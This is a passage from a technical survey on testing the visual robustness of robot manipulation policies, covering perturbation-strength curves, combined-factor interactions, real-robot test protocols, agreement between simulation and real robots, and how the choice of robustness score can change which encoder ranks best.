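|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured light | 96.7 | 93.3 | 6.7 |
| Shadows | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Dim light | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| Overexposure | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| External camera moved | 85 | 45 | 50 |
| Wrist camera moved | 60 | 25 | 10 |

Moving a camera hurt π0.5 and π0-FAST more than any change in lighting did, but shadows and overexposure hurt π0 more than moving either camera did. *RoboLab*'s summary figure of 90–100% success under changed lighting does not fit π0's results at all.

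Reporting success at several perturbation strengths avoids much of this problem. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) recommends increasing perturbations systematically, partly for this reason. For each encoder and factor, one can plot success against degrees of rotation, centimetres of displacement or relative brightness, starting at zero perturbation. A result such as "success halves at a rotation of 8° or at 30% of the original brightness" is more useful than a ranking of factors, because a reader can compare it with conditions in a particular workshop.

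Factor World shows how much the chosen strength matters. As Xie and colleagues widened the range of camera positions in equal steps from 2.5 to 7.5 cm, the generalisation gap roughly doubled, and the same happened with table positions. A factor whose gap fell between the narrow-range and wide-range camera results would therefore seem harder than camera position if the test used the narrow range, and easier if it used the wide one.

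Some benchmarks don't support such curves. As *RageVLA* notes, the position test on LIBERO-PRO's leaderboard has no strength setting, and the released files contain graded shifts for only one of the benchmark's four task suites.

*RoboLab* takes a different approach to the same question. It moves the cameras by random amounts and estimates how these displacements $\theta$ are distributed among the successful attempts. By Bayes' rule,

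$$p(\theta \mid \text{success}) = \frac{p(\text{success} \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(\text{success})} .$$

If all displacements are equally likely in the test, the distribution of displacements among successful attempts has the same shape as the curve of success rate against displacement. For the wrist camera, it peaked sharply near zero, so success mostly required the camera to stay close to its usual place. But a policy that always succeeds near zero and one that succeeds there only 10% of the time can produce the same distribution, so the success rates are also needed.

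The simulator's realism limits the lighting curves in particular. *Toward Visually Realistic Simulation* (2026) points out that some 3D objects have baked lighting, meaning that their surface colour includes light and shadow from the original scene. These shadows stay in place when the simulated lamp moves. The paper's benchmark, VISER, uses over 1,000 objects without this defect.

### One factor at a time, or several together?

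Tests that change one factor at a time are easier to interpret than tests that change several. *Learning to See and Act* (2025) uses COLOSSEUM's method to build six test sets that each change one factor. But a robot that moves to another room gets a new table, new lighting and a slightly different camera pose at once. Combinations also need to be tested, because single-factor results don't necessarily predict success under combined changes.

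Xie and colleagues concluded that most pairs of factors do not compound. In simulation, they tested all 21 pairs of seven factors and compared the success rate under both changes with the rate under the harder change alone. The two rates differed by no more than 6% in relative terms for 16 of the pairs. Some combinations, such as new lighting with new distractors, seemed easier than the harder factor alone, although a few such results are expected by chance among 21 pairs.

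On the real robot, a new table texture gave 52.8% success alone, 50.0% with new distractors and 55.6% with a new background. With 36 attempts per condition, each combination differs from the texture-only result by only one success. These results fit the conclusion but can't rule out a moderate compounding effect.

Fei and colleagues got a different result in LIBERO-Plus when they tested OpenVLA-OFT on all 15 pairs of six factors, with 2,000 attempts per pair. Success under both changes was between 18% and 51% lower, in relative terms, than under the harder change alone. One plausible reason for the difference is that Xie and colleagues trained their simulated policies in environments that already varied every factor, whereas OpenVLA-OFT was trained on LIBERO's standard scenes.

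#### What the gap measure shows

Fei and colleagues summarise their result with a "compositionality gap". Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate without perturbations, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one of the two, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. They divide each rate by the sum of all four, $S$, which gives the share of successes that would come from each condition if all four were equally common. The gap is the covariance between the two perturbations among these successes. It simplifies to

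$$\Delta = \frac{s_{11}s_{00} - s_{10}s_{01}}{S^2} .$$

The gap is negative exactly when $s_{11}$ is smaller than $s_{10}s_{01}/s_{00}$, the success rate expected if each perturbation independently makes a fixed share of otherwise successful attempts fail. For example, if one perturbation leaves 80% of the original successes and the other leaves 50%, both together should leave 40%.

In Fei and colleagues' test, the gap was negative for all 15 pairs, and significantly so for 12. They conclude that generalisation is "intrinsically non-decomposable" and that the policy's learned features are entangled. The measure is not enough to establish this, because failures can also combine without any interaction between the perturbations.

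Suppose new lighting causes failures only on dark objects, a moved camera causes failures only on distant ones, and no object is both dark and distant. The losses then add up, so success under both changes is $s_{10} + s_{01} - s_{00}$. This is lower than the product predicts, so the gap is negative even though neither change makes the policy more vulnerable to the other.

This sum is the lowest success rate possible without interaction. If $s_{11}$ is lower, some attempts must succeed under either change alone but fail under both. The table applies this test to six of the pairs, using OpenVLA-OFT's usual 97.1% as the success rate without perturbations.

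| Pair | Each alone (%) | Both (%) | Product prediction (%) | Lowest without interaction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background, light | 85.8, 82.1 | 67.1 | 72.5 | 70.8 |
| Background, camera | 85.8, 57.3 | 37.7 | 50.6 | 46.0 |
| Light, camera | 82.1, 57.3 | 39.7 | 48.4 | 42.3 |
| Background, noise | 85.8, 71.5 | 51.1 | 63.1 | 60.2 |
| Camera, noise | 57.3, 71.5 | 36.7 | 42.2 | 31.7 |
| Camera, starting pose | 57.3, 39.1 | 19.1 | 23.1 | 0 |

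Of the 15 pairs, seven had success below the lowest value possible without interaction, and eight had success above it. The difference from that value has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the evidence for an interaction is clear only when a new background is combined with a moved camera or with sensor noise. In the eight pairs above that value, the perturbations may simply affect different attempts.

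Two changes can have a real interaction in their effect on success even if the encoder's features aren't entangled. With a gripper that tolerates an error of 10 mm, two changes that each shift the hand by 6 mm in the same direction do no harm alone but cause a miss together. Finding out whether the encoder is responsible would require measuring its features under both changes as well as the robot's success.

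A test needs both variants that change one factor and variants that change several at once. Testing five strengths of three factors separately takes 15 conditions, whereas testing every combination would take 125. A good compromise is to test each strength of each factor separately and add a random sample of combinations within the range expected where the robot will work.

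## How to run a perturbed test on a real robot

In a test on a real robot, unlike in a simulator, a person has to adjust the lamp and put the objects back, so most tests have only a few dozen attempts per condition. One physical action also tends to change several things. Moving a lamp half a metre changes the brightness of the table, the position of every shadow and, if the camera sets its exposure automatically, the brightness of the whole image.

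Conditions can also change unintentionally. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, describe a policy for folding a T-shirt that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. They ran it again from the same starting positions after a reorganisation of the lab, and it failed all eight times. If the reorganisation had made no difference, the chance that all eight later attempts would fail was only about 1 in 500. They suspect a distribution shift but do not identify its cause. If they had tested one encoder before the reorganisation and another after it, the second would have looked much worse because of the change in the lab.

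### A protocol

1. Write down what counts as success before the first attempt.
2. Measure the pose of each camera relative to the robot, and the light level at several points on the table.
3. Lock exposure and white balance at the values used for the demonstrations, or leave them automatic and record what they do.
4. Photograph each starting layout and restore it from the photograph before every attempt.
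5. Give each policy an anonymous label. For each layout, run all the policies in a new random order before moving to the next layout.
6. Test the unperturbed scene first, then the perturbed ones, then the unperturbed scene again.
7. Repeat the measurements from step 2 at the end.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend the written criterion, the matched starting positions and the blind, interleaved attempts for any comparison of robot policies. A test of visual robustness also needs the camera and light measurements and the second unperturbed run.

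The success criterion has to settle borderline cases. Three researchers once watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two scored the trial as a failure and one as a success. *GenPA* (2026) is stricter in its cable task, counting a trial as a success only if the robot unplugs the connector, inserts it into the target port and lets go within 50 seconds, without dropping it. Kress-Gazit and colleagues advise having the task's designer write the criterion and someone else apply it, which exposes gaps in the wording. They also advise against letting the people who recorded the demonstrations run the evaluation, because those people know how to arrange a scene so that the robot succeeds.

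### Measuring the camera and the light

Software can calculate a camera's pose from a printed marker at a known position on the table. A quicker check is to overlay the current image on one saved from the demonstrations. In a 224-pixel image with a 60-degree field of view, turning the camera 1° sideways shifts the picture by about 3 pixels, which is enough to notice in the overlay.

A light meter on the table doesn't measure the brightness of the images the policy receives, and automatic exposure can hide much of a lighting change, as it did in Cowling's dim room. It is therefore worth also recording the exposure time, gain, white balance and average pixel value in each colour channel. Locking the camera settings tests how the encoder handles a darker image, while leaving them automatic tests the camera and encoder together, which is closer to the conditions a deployed robot will face. Both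 tests are reasonable, but their results aren't comparable.

Two lamps in different positions can help to test the direction of light separately from its brightness. With the blinds closed to keep out sunlight, the tester dims each lamp until the meter gives the same reading at the centre of the workspace, then switches between them. Switching moves the shadows and highlights but keeps the overall brightness roughly constant.

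### Putting the objects back

Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies from five starting positions. Overall success rates were similar, at 72% and 80%, but both policies always succeeded from three of the positions and mostly failed from a fourth. Because success can depend this much on the starting position, a comparison needs to test every policy from the same positions, on a real robot as in simulation.

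Image overlays make the objects' starting positions repeatable. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), a computer generates the starting positions in a simulator, renders them from the real camera's viewpoint, and overlays the result on the live video. The operator then moves the real objects until they match. If a test moves the camera, the reference image no longer fits the view. Using a separate fixed camera for the overlay, whose images the policy never receives, solves this problem.

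### Order, blinding and drift

*The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) follows the interleaving rule closely. At each starting position, the operator runs every policy in random order without knowing which is which, so slow changes in the light, the hardware or the operator's attention affect all the policies about equally. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a variant for tests with changing scenes, in which the evaluator draws a scene at random, runs every policy on it once and then draws another.

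Testing an extra policy a week later brings drift back in, even on the saved layouts. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) compared three policies blind, with layouts restored from photographs. It later added two control policies and ran all five together on three further layouts. *Mulligan* (2026) avoided the problem in its cable-routing task by saving the policies from every round of training and testing all 15 in one block at the end. It also kept the list that matched labels to policies sealed until the session was over.

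Blinding has limits here. An operator soon recognises a policy that never gets near the object, and nobody can hide a blue tablecloth.

Interleaving protects only the comparison between encoders. Replacing a tabletop takes much longer than loading another policy, so a team will usually finish all its attempts on one tabletop before fitting the next. Any drift in the meantime, such as wear on the gripper pads, is then counted as part of the new tabletop's effect. The second unperturbed run checks for this drift. Suppose success is 80% on the original tabletop, 30% on the new one and 75% when the original is put back. Drift is then an unlikely explanation for the drop. If the last result is 40% instead, the team can't tell how much of the drop the new tabletop caused, although it can still compare the encoders on each tabletop. A second run of 20 attempts can detect only large drifts.

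### How recent studies changed the scene

**Camera.** Wang and colleagues tested RayViT on a real robot by switching from one external camera to another in a different position. This is easy to repeat because nobody has to remount a camera between conditions. But two cameras can differ in lens and colour as well as pose, and testing a single new pose can't show at what angle the policy begins to fail. Running a few attempts with the second camera in the first one's position would show whether the change of camera itself affects the results.

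**Light.** Sharma and colleagues added a bulb for their CAIP test. It brightened the scene and cast new shadows, so either change could have caused the failures. In *GenPA*, the room lights were off and the scene was lit by the LED of the phone filming it. That changes brightness, colour and direction at once, and the light moves with the phone. In their relighting study, Jin and colleagues used a programmable LED panel, which can reproduce the same colour and intensity for every policy.

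Altering the camera images in software is the most repeatable way to perturb a test. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* halves the pixel values, a change that is the same on the robot as in simulation, but this doesn't reproduce the sensor noise and longer exposures that come with a dark room.

Ding and colleagues tested policies on a blue and a brown tabletop. A replacement tabletop can also differ in height, friction and gloss. If it is strongly coloured, it reflects tinted light onto the objects and may shift the camera's white balance. Xie and colleagues used patterned paper, which at least keeps the height nearly constant.

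Testing on two tabletops gives little evidence about surfaces in general. *RoboAug* (2026) covered far more in its real-robot tests, with 170 unfamiliar background textures and 20 lighting settings, including three in which the light changed colour during the attempt. However, it tested all 170 textures on a single task.

### Does simulation predict the real result?

Most of this real-robot testing would be unnecessary if simulation ranked encoders correctly. Silwal, Yadav and colleagues (2023) tested whether it does in *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations*, using five encoders: R3M, CLIP, MVP and two sizes of VC-1. A three-fingered robot pushed a cube; an arm reached for a target, picked up a bottle and opened a drawer; and a mobile robot drove to a place shown in a photograph. The team built a matching simulation for each task and ran the real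 robots for over 110 hours.

For the first four tasks, they trained one set of policies on real demonstrations and another on simulated ones, with frozen encoders and three training seeds. Across the 20 combinations of encoder and task, simulated and real success had a correlation of 0.895 (the paper's introduction gives 0.929). Success on CortexBench, an existing collection of simulated tasks, had a correlation of −0.475 with real success. The matched simulations copied the real camera placement and number of demonstrations. As in the real tests, they used the last checkpoint of each training run, because finding the best one on a real robot would take too many rollouts.

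The correlation of 0.895 overstates how well simulation predicts which encoder will work best on a robot. Reaching succeeded about 90% of the time in both simulation and the real world, and cube pushing about 40%, so differences between tasks produce much of the correlation. Subtracting each task's average from the published success rates leaves only the differences between encoders, and the correlation falls to about 0.66. The smaller VC-1 had the best average over the four tasks both in simulation and on the robots. But the larger VC-1 came second in simulation, with an average of 66%, and third on the robots, with 56%.

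A simulator that predicts how encoders will perform on a real robot may still not produce policies that work on one. When Silwal and colleagues ran simulation-trained policies on the real arm, all five encoders scored 0% on reaching and on the bottle task. Navigation was the exception, with the larger VC-1 reaching 90% in a real apartment after reinforcement learning in 800 simulated homes.

Silwal and colleagues did not deliberately change the scene's appearance, but one of their results suggests what such a test might find. Among variants of VC-1, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.68 for policies trained without image augmentation and 0.55 for those trained with it. The augmented drawer policies succeeded 63–73% of the time on the robot and 40–47% in simulation. Silwal and colleagues suspect that augmentation made the policies more robust, a benefit that would not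 show up in a simulation whose appearance never varies.

#### Simulations built from photographs

Newer work reconstructs a particular real scene in simulation. The soft-body study does this with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, blurred blobs of colour that a computer can render from new angles. It compared policy checkpoints in simulation and on the robot, and the lowest correlation it found between the two sets of results was 0.897.

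Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *RoboSnap*, build a simulated scene from a single photograph and report a meaningful correlation with real performance. Alongside the correlation, they use a measure of wrong rankings called mean maximum rank violation. For $N$ policies with real success rates $R_i$ and simulated rates $S_i$, it is

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\, |R_i - R_j|\;\mathbf{1}\big[(S_i < S_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\big] ,$$

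where the last factor is 1 if simulation puts the pair in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Suppose three encoders score 80%, 60% and 50% on the robot but 70%, 72% and 40% in simulation. Simulation swaps the first two, which are really 20 points apart, so the measure is (20 + 20 + 0) / 3, or about 13 points. Swapping two encoders that are almost equally good would cost very little.

#### Agreement under perturbation

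A simulation that matches the real robot in the original scene can still give the wrong effect for a new lamp. Ding and colleagues changed the background, lighting and clutter both in simulation and on the real robot, so their results allow a rough check. The table gives success rates for the policy with ordinary training. The real-robot figure for background changes is the average over the two tabletops.

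| Condition | Simulation (%) | Robot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original scene | 74.9 | 80.7 |
| New background | 7.6 | 1.0 |
| Changed light | 65.9 | 10.0 |
| Added objects | 18.6 | 49.3 |

Simulation and the real robot agree well on the original scene and the new background, but disagree badly on changed light and added objects. Changed light was the mildest perturbation in simulation and nearly the worst on the robot. Simulation correctly showed that training with hidden image regions helps in all four conditions, but it greatly underestimated the gain under changed light and overestimated the gain with added objects.

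This comparison is only a rough test of the simulator. The simulated results cover 50 tasks and the real ones cover five, the policies were trained separately, and the simulated lighting was not matched to the real lighting. Ding and colleagues describe the real condition only as reduced illumination, without giving a light level or camera settings.

The effect of lighting differs between real-robot studies too. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), which also changed one factor at a time on physical robots, lighting had the smallest effect and distractor objects the largest. A policy can tolerate one lamp and fail under another, so the label "changed lighting" is too vague for comparing two studies.

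A better test would be to measure the real lamp and camera, reproduce both in the simulator, and compare how many percentage points of success rate each encoder loses in simulation and on the real robot. Correlating these losses is a stricter test than correlating the success rates, because an encoder that does well in the original scene will often do well after the change too. Until someone has done this for a range of encoders, simulation is a reasonable way to narrow down a list of candidates, but not to predict how much a real lamp will lower their success rates.

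### Scenes drawn at random

If the physical test scenes are fixed, a team that knows them, for example which three tablecloths will be used, can tune its training to them. In *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026) propose fixing only the distribution of scenes and drawing new ones at test time. They use "seed" to mean a scene seed, not a training seed.

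Their benchmark uses a common IKEA shelf with 12 compartments. A program leaves six of them empty and fills the others with doors or drawers from a pool of up to 82 inserts. For search tasks, it also chooses among 79 household objects. It then produces assembly instructions that let any laboratory with the parts rebuild the scene.

Gläßer and colleagues used it to compare two mobile robots, a Spot and a Stretch 3, over 568 attempts at opening doors and drawers in two countries. Spot opened 71% of the doors and 88% of the drawers, while Stretch opened 18% and 64%. With only a few scenes, they could easily have ranked the robots wrongly on drawers, since Spot opened only 65% in one subset and Stretch opened 71% in another.

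Let $K$ be the number of scenes per robot, $J$ the number of attempts at each task in a scene and $p$ the share of scenes that both robots face. If $\sigma^2_{\text{scene}}$ is the variance in success between scenes and $B$ the chance variance within a scene, the difference between the robots' average success rates has a variance of about

$$\frac{2\left[(1-p)\,\sigma^2_{\text{scene}} + B/J\right]}{K} .$$

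Running more attempts per scene shrinks only the second term. Using the same scenes for both robots removes the first term, provided that a difficult scene lowers both success rates equally. This may not hold, because one encoder can fail under red light and another on a patterned table, and some of the variance between scenes would then remain.

A team can easily test every encoder on the same scenes if one robot runs them all. It could publish a range of lamp positions, camera angles and table coverings, draw a random combination on the day of the test, and run every encoder on it before drawing the next. The shelf benchmark doesn't do this, because its seeds set the inserts and objects but not the lighting or the camera.

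It also doesn't show how precisely different people would rebuild the same scene, because one researcher assembled the shared scenes in both laboratories. The work is slow, too. About 150 attempts with Spot took one person three days.

### Shared and remote test sites

A laboratory without a suitable robot can have its policy run on someone else's. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) offers remote access to 18 real tasks on three kinds of robot, with a standard layout, lighting and reset procedure. These standard conditions make results comparable over time, but they remove the changes that a robustness test needs. The benchmark's unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting and clutter are instead in 12 of its 42 simulated tasks.

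*RoboArena* (2025) describes lighting, camera angles and backgrounds as extremely difficult to match across institutions, so it doesn't require sites to match them. Evaluators at different sites compare two policies at a time, double-blind, without a prescribed scene or task, and the system combines many comparisons into a ranking. This tests the policies under varied real conditions, but the ranking can't show whether a policy lost because of the lighting, the viewpoint or the task.

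*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* describes the platform that comes closest to a shared test of visual robustness. Participants upload policies trained in simulation, and the organisers run them on standard physical robots. The study's own real-world tests start with a white background, constant light and no distractors, then vary the background, the lighting and other factors separately. Because participants submit whole policies, comparing encoders this way requires uploading policies that differ only in the encoder.

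## How to score robustness

A perturbed test produces a separate success rate for every combination of encoder, task, factor and strength. Identifying the most robust encoder requires condensing these rates into a few numbers, and the choice of formula can determine which encoder ranks first.

### The candidate scores

Let $S_0$ be a policy's success rate under its training conditions and $S_k$ its success rate when factor $k$ is shifted. For a factor with adjustable strength, let $S(s)$ be the success rate at strength $s$.

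| Score | Formula | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted success | $S_k$ | How often will the robot succeed after this change? |
| Absolute drop | $S_0 - S_k$ | How many more attempts in 100 will fail? |
| Retained share | $S_k / S_0$ | What fraction of the original success rate is left? |
| Worst case | $\min_k S_k$ | How often will the robot succeed under the most harmful change tested? |
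| Area under the curve | $\frac{1}{s_{\max}}\int_0^{s_{\max}} S(s)\,ds$ | What is the average success rate up to strength $s_{\max}$? |
| Effective robustness | $S_k - \beta(S_0)$ | Is shifted success higher than usual for a policy with this $S_0$? |

Here $\beta$ is a trend line fitted to other policies.

Shifted success is the natural score for choosing a system to deploy. The drop and the retained share are meant to separate the effect of the change from the policy's general skill, but they can give a poor policy a good score. A policy that ignored its cameras would have a drop of zero and a retained share of 100%, even if it rarely succeeded.

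### Published results with more than one winner

The lighting test of CAIP, the encoder pretrained on human hand movements, shows how much the choice of score matters. The last two columns are calculated from the averages that Sharma and colleagues published.

| Encoder | Change | Original (%) | Shifted (%) | Drop (points) | Retained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Lights dimmed | 36.1 | 24.3 | 11.8 | 67 |
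| MVP | Lights dimmed | 52.1 | 17.4 | 34.7 | 33 |
| CAIP | Lights dimmed | 81.3 | 43.1 | 38.2 | 53 |
| Qwen3.5 | Bulb added | 36.1 | 22.2 | 13.9 | 62 |
| MVP | Bulb added | 52.1 | 5.6 | 46.5 | 11 |
| CAIP | Bulb added | 81.3 | 51.4 | 29.9 | 63 |

In dim light, Qwen3.5's encoder has the smallest drop in success rate and retains the largest share of its original rate, but CAIP succeeds nearly twice as often. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen3.5 sometimes retains more, note that it started with a lower success rate, and call CAIP the most robust "in absolute terms". CAIP does have the highest success rate under the shifted conditions, but its absolute drop was larger than Qwen3.5's in both lighting tests and in a third test with added objects.

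CAIP is the better choice for a dim workshop. These results don't show whether its features change less than Qwen3.5's, because the two policies' success rates are so different before the lighting changes. Comparing CAIP with MVP on the soap task is fairer because both start above 90%, and CAIP does better on every measure when the bulb is added.

The same problem appears in Wang and colleagues' test with moved cameras. CamPose is their name for the earlier method that adds ray maps after the image encoder.

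| Policy | Original (%) | Cameras moved (%) | Drop (points) | Retained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CamPose | 21.8 | 21.4 | 0.4 | 98 |
| RayViT | 39.8 | 37.3 | 2.5 | 94 |
| RayViT, class token only | 43.2 | 37.0 | 6.2 | 86 |
| Adapt3R | 41.7 | 28.5 | 13.2 | 68 |
| Images only | 42.5 | 24.0 | 18.5 | 56 |
| Point map | 42.1 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 49 |

CamPose has by far the smallest drop, but with moved cameras it still succeeds less often than the policy that receives only images. Its drop is small mostly because its success rate was already low before the cameras moved.

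The success rate with displaced cameras is an incomplete score if the cameras are displaced only a fraction $q$ of the time. The expected success rate is then $(1-q)S_0 + qS_k$. By this measure, the full RayViT beats the images-only policy once $q$ exceeds about 17%. The version that uses ray maps only in the class token beats the full one unless $q$ exceeds about 92%, but this second threshold is very uncertain because the two versions differ by only 0.3 points with displaced cameras.

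### Floors, ceilings and unstable ratios

A policy's success rate can't fall by more than its starting value, which creates a floor effect when that value is low. In a simulated test by Sharma and colleagues, policies with VC-1 and MVP encoders never stacked cubes successfully, so no perturbation could have lowered their scores.

Success rates can also be too high to distinguish encoders. In that test, policies using four of the six encoders pushed a cube successfully in all 12 attempts, which hides any difference in their margins. Suppose the task tolerates an error of 10 mm. A policy that is usually 2 mm off and one that is usually 9 mm off both score 100%. If new lighting adds 3 mm to each error, only the second policy starts to fail, even though the two encoders' features may have changed equally.

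*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides a large-scale example of a floor effect. It tested 14 policies, each on 8,000 pairs of simulated attempts. Both attempts in a pair begin identically, but in one of them the camera, the light, the target's position or another factor changes as the gripper approaches the object. SmolVLA had the smallest drop in success rate, 11.0 points, because it succeeded only 26.1% of the time without a change. MolmoAct2 dropped by 13.4 points, from 80.3% to 66.9%.

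Comparing the pairs also shows that the retained share includes successes in cases that the policy failed without the change. SmolVLA's retained share is 58%, but it repeated only 44% of its original successes. Its other successes with the change were in 287 cases that it had failed without it. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report conditional regression, the share of original successes that turn into failures, which is 56% for SmolVLA and 21% for MolmoAct2.

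Conditional regression also depends on the policy's original success rate. Suppose all scenes are equally hard and a harmless change only gives each attempt a fresh chance. A policy that succeeds 26% of the time would then lose 74% of its successes, while one that succeeds 80% of the time would lose 20%. Running the unchanged scenes twice with different random seeds would show how many successes disappear by chance.

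Ratios are unstable when the starting success rate is low. On the lamp task, Qwen3.5 went from one success in 12 under the original light to two in the dark, a retained share of 200%. One more success under the original light would have lowered that share to 100%.

Averaging such ratios distorts the whole comparison. The mean of the three per-task retained shares in dim light is 92% for Qwen3.5, compared with 67% if calculated from the average success rates. MVP and CAIP tie at 50%, although CAIP's shifted success is about two and a half times as high. The tie is due to the lamp task, where MVP succeeded once in 12 attempts both before and after the change, which counts as retaining 100%. It is safer to average the success rates before dividing, and to leave out the ratio when training-condition success is below about 20%. In *LIBERO-MAX*, near-zero drops clustered below that level.

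### Worst cases and areas under the curve

An average over factors can hide a complete failure under one of them. *LIBERO-MAX* includes changes to camera pose, lighting and surface texture. The policy X-VLA lost 55.9 points when the camera moved but hardly changed under new lighting or textures, an average drop of 18.7 points. Another policy, DiT4DiT, lost 31.5, 7.6 and 24.4 points respectively, an average of 21.2. X-VLA's average drop is slightly smaller than DiT4DiT's, but its largest drop is about 24 points larger.

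The worst case is the right score when any one of the changes could occur and a failure would be serious. But it is biased downwards, because the lowest measured success rate reflects bad luck as well as the difficulty of the factor. If a policy's true success rate is 50% under each of five factors, and each test has 20 attempts, the lowest of the five measured rates will be about 37% on average. Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only between tests with the same factors and similar numbers of attempts.

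*Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) applies a stricter version of worst-case scoring to 400 matched scenes. A scene counts as a success only if the policy succeeds in it under each of six perturbations, tested separately. A policy with 80% success under every perturbation would score 80% if it always failed in the same scenes, but 26% if its failures were independent. The usual worst-case score, the lowest success rate under any single perturbation, would be 80% in both situations.

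With several perturbation strengths $s_0 = 0 < s_1 < \dots < s_{\max}$, the area under the curve is approximately

$$A \approx \frac{1}{s_{\max}}\sum_j \frac{S(s_j) + S(s_{j+1})}{2}\,(s_{j+1} - s_j) .$$

A published area under the success curve means little without the range and spacing of the shifts tested. Zhang and colleagues tested X-VLA with the camera moved from the start of the attempt. Its success rate was 68.2% with no shift, 36.0% at a quarter of the full shift, 7.0% at half and 1.3% at the full shift, which gives an area of 20.5%. The area would have been 36.8% if the test had stopped at half the shift, and 25.9% if the four strengths had been treated as equally spaced.

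A second paper titled *Beyond Binary Success*, on diagnosing fine-grained manipulation, uses the area over four levels and warns against merging different perturbations into a single robustness score. Even for one perturbation, different curves can have the same area. At four equally spaced strengths, success rates of 80%, 70%, 30% and 0% and success rates of 80%, 45%, 40% and 30% both give an area of 46.7%. The first policy is better if the camera is occasionally nudged, and the second is better if the camera may end up far from its original position.

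### Effective robustness

Effective robustness comes from image classification. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one classifier whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on a new test set, and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher shifted accuracy, but one would expect that from its higher original accuracy. To separate the two, they compare each classifier with a trend:

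1. They measure the original and shifted accuracy of 78 standard classifiers, trained without any special robustness method.
2. They transform every accuracy $x$ to $\operatorname{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.
3. They fit a straight line, $\operatorname{logit}\beta(x) = a + b\,\operatorname{logit}(x)$.
4. A classifier's effective robustness is its shifted accuracy minus the accuracy $\beta$ that the line predicts.

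On one replacement for the ImageNet test set, the line fitted almost perfectly. But a model that scores above the line isn't necessarily useful. In a test on neighbouring video frames, classifiers trained to resist adversarial images (images altered on purpose to cause errors) averaged 6.7 points above the line. Yet their accuracy on the shifted data averaged 8.5 points lower than that of comparable models without this training. Taori and colleagues call this second difference relative robustness and require both differences to be positive. CamPose would fail the second requirement, since it scores 2.6 points below the images-only policy when the cameras are moved.

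A similar line fits the 14 policies of *LIBERO-MAX* well, with $b = 0.99$, $a = -0.81$ and $r^2 = 0.97$. SmolVLA is only 1.3 points above the line, so its small drop is about what we'd expect from its low starting level. HiMem-WAM has the highest effective robustness, at 3.4 points. The smallest drop, the highest shifted success and the highest effective robustness belong to three different policies. The fit includes changes that aren't visual, such as moving the target, and depends heavily on the two weakest policies.

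For camera changes alone, such a line may not exist. When Zhang and colleagues moved the camera from the start, X-VLA's success rate fell from 68.2% to 1.3%, π0.5's from 79.5% to 51.3% and HiMem-WAM's from 72.5% to 68.8%. Original success poorly predicts shifted success here. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) also found image-classification shifts without a linear trend, so evaluators need to plot the data before using this score.

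A study like Burns and colleagues', which used 15 encoders in otherwise identical policies, could provide enough points to fit a line. Comparing released policies is harder because their training data differ, so a test scene may resemble one policy's training data but not another's. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) examines this problem for image classifiers.

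### Partial credit

Sharma and colleagues label their percentages as success rates, but the scores include partial credit, so they can rise in steps of 1/48 instead of 1/12. In the soap task, picking up the dispenser and aligning it over the bowl earns a quarter of a point, and dispensing soap earns a full point. In the shorts task, one fold earns a quarter of a point and both folds earn a full point. The lamp task is the only one scored simply as success or failure.

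Partial credit obscures the success rate most at low scores, which are common after a perturbation. CAIP's 93.8% on the soap task with the bulb must come from 11 full successes and one partial credit, but its 20.8% on the shorts task in dim light could come from two full successes, one or none.

The main conclusions still hold in this case. Over the three tasks in dim light, CAIP must have fully succeeded in 12 to 15 of 36 attempts, and Qwen3.5 in 7 or 8. CAIP still has the higher shifted success, and Qwen3.5 still has the larger retained share.

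Partial credit is useful because it shows where an attempt failed. *Beyond Binary Success* also found that partial-credit scores tend to distinguish two policies in fewer attempts than yes-or-no results from the same rollouts. But the scores depend on how the evaluator chooses to assign points. *RoboChallenge* (2025) gives up to 10 points per attempt and deducts half a point for each retry, so a robot that succeeds after many retries can score lower than one that fails at the last step.

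*Mind2Act World* (2026) reports both the strict success rate and a score from 0 to 100 that reaches 100 only if the robot completes the task. Reporting both also suits perturbed tests, where a policy may still reach for the object but no longer finish the task.

Measures based only on successful attempts can also mislead. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) found that π0.5's gripper movements varied 28% less under changed lighting in one group of tasks. The policy may have become more consistent, or the attempts that needed a second grasp may have failed and dropped out of the sample.

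### Averaging over tasks and factors

Averaging drops in success equally across tasks gives little influence to tasks the policy could hardly do in the first place. In Wang and colleagues' simulated kitchen, three of the 16 tasks (closing a drawer and switching a microwave on and off) account for over 40% of the images-only policy's total drop. The four pick-and-place tasks account for about 9%, because the policy rarely succeeded at them even before the cameras moved.

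Gains and losses on different tasks can also cancel in an average. On the real robot, RayViT's average fell by only 0.12 completed stages per attempt when one camera was replaced, but it lost 0.65 stages on the drawer task and gained 0.50 on pick-and-place. The average also uses raw stage counts, so the task with three stages counts for less than the others, which have four.

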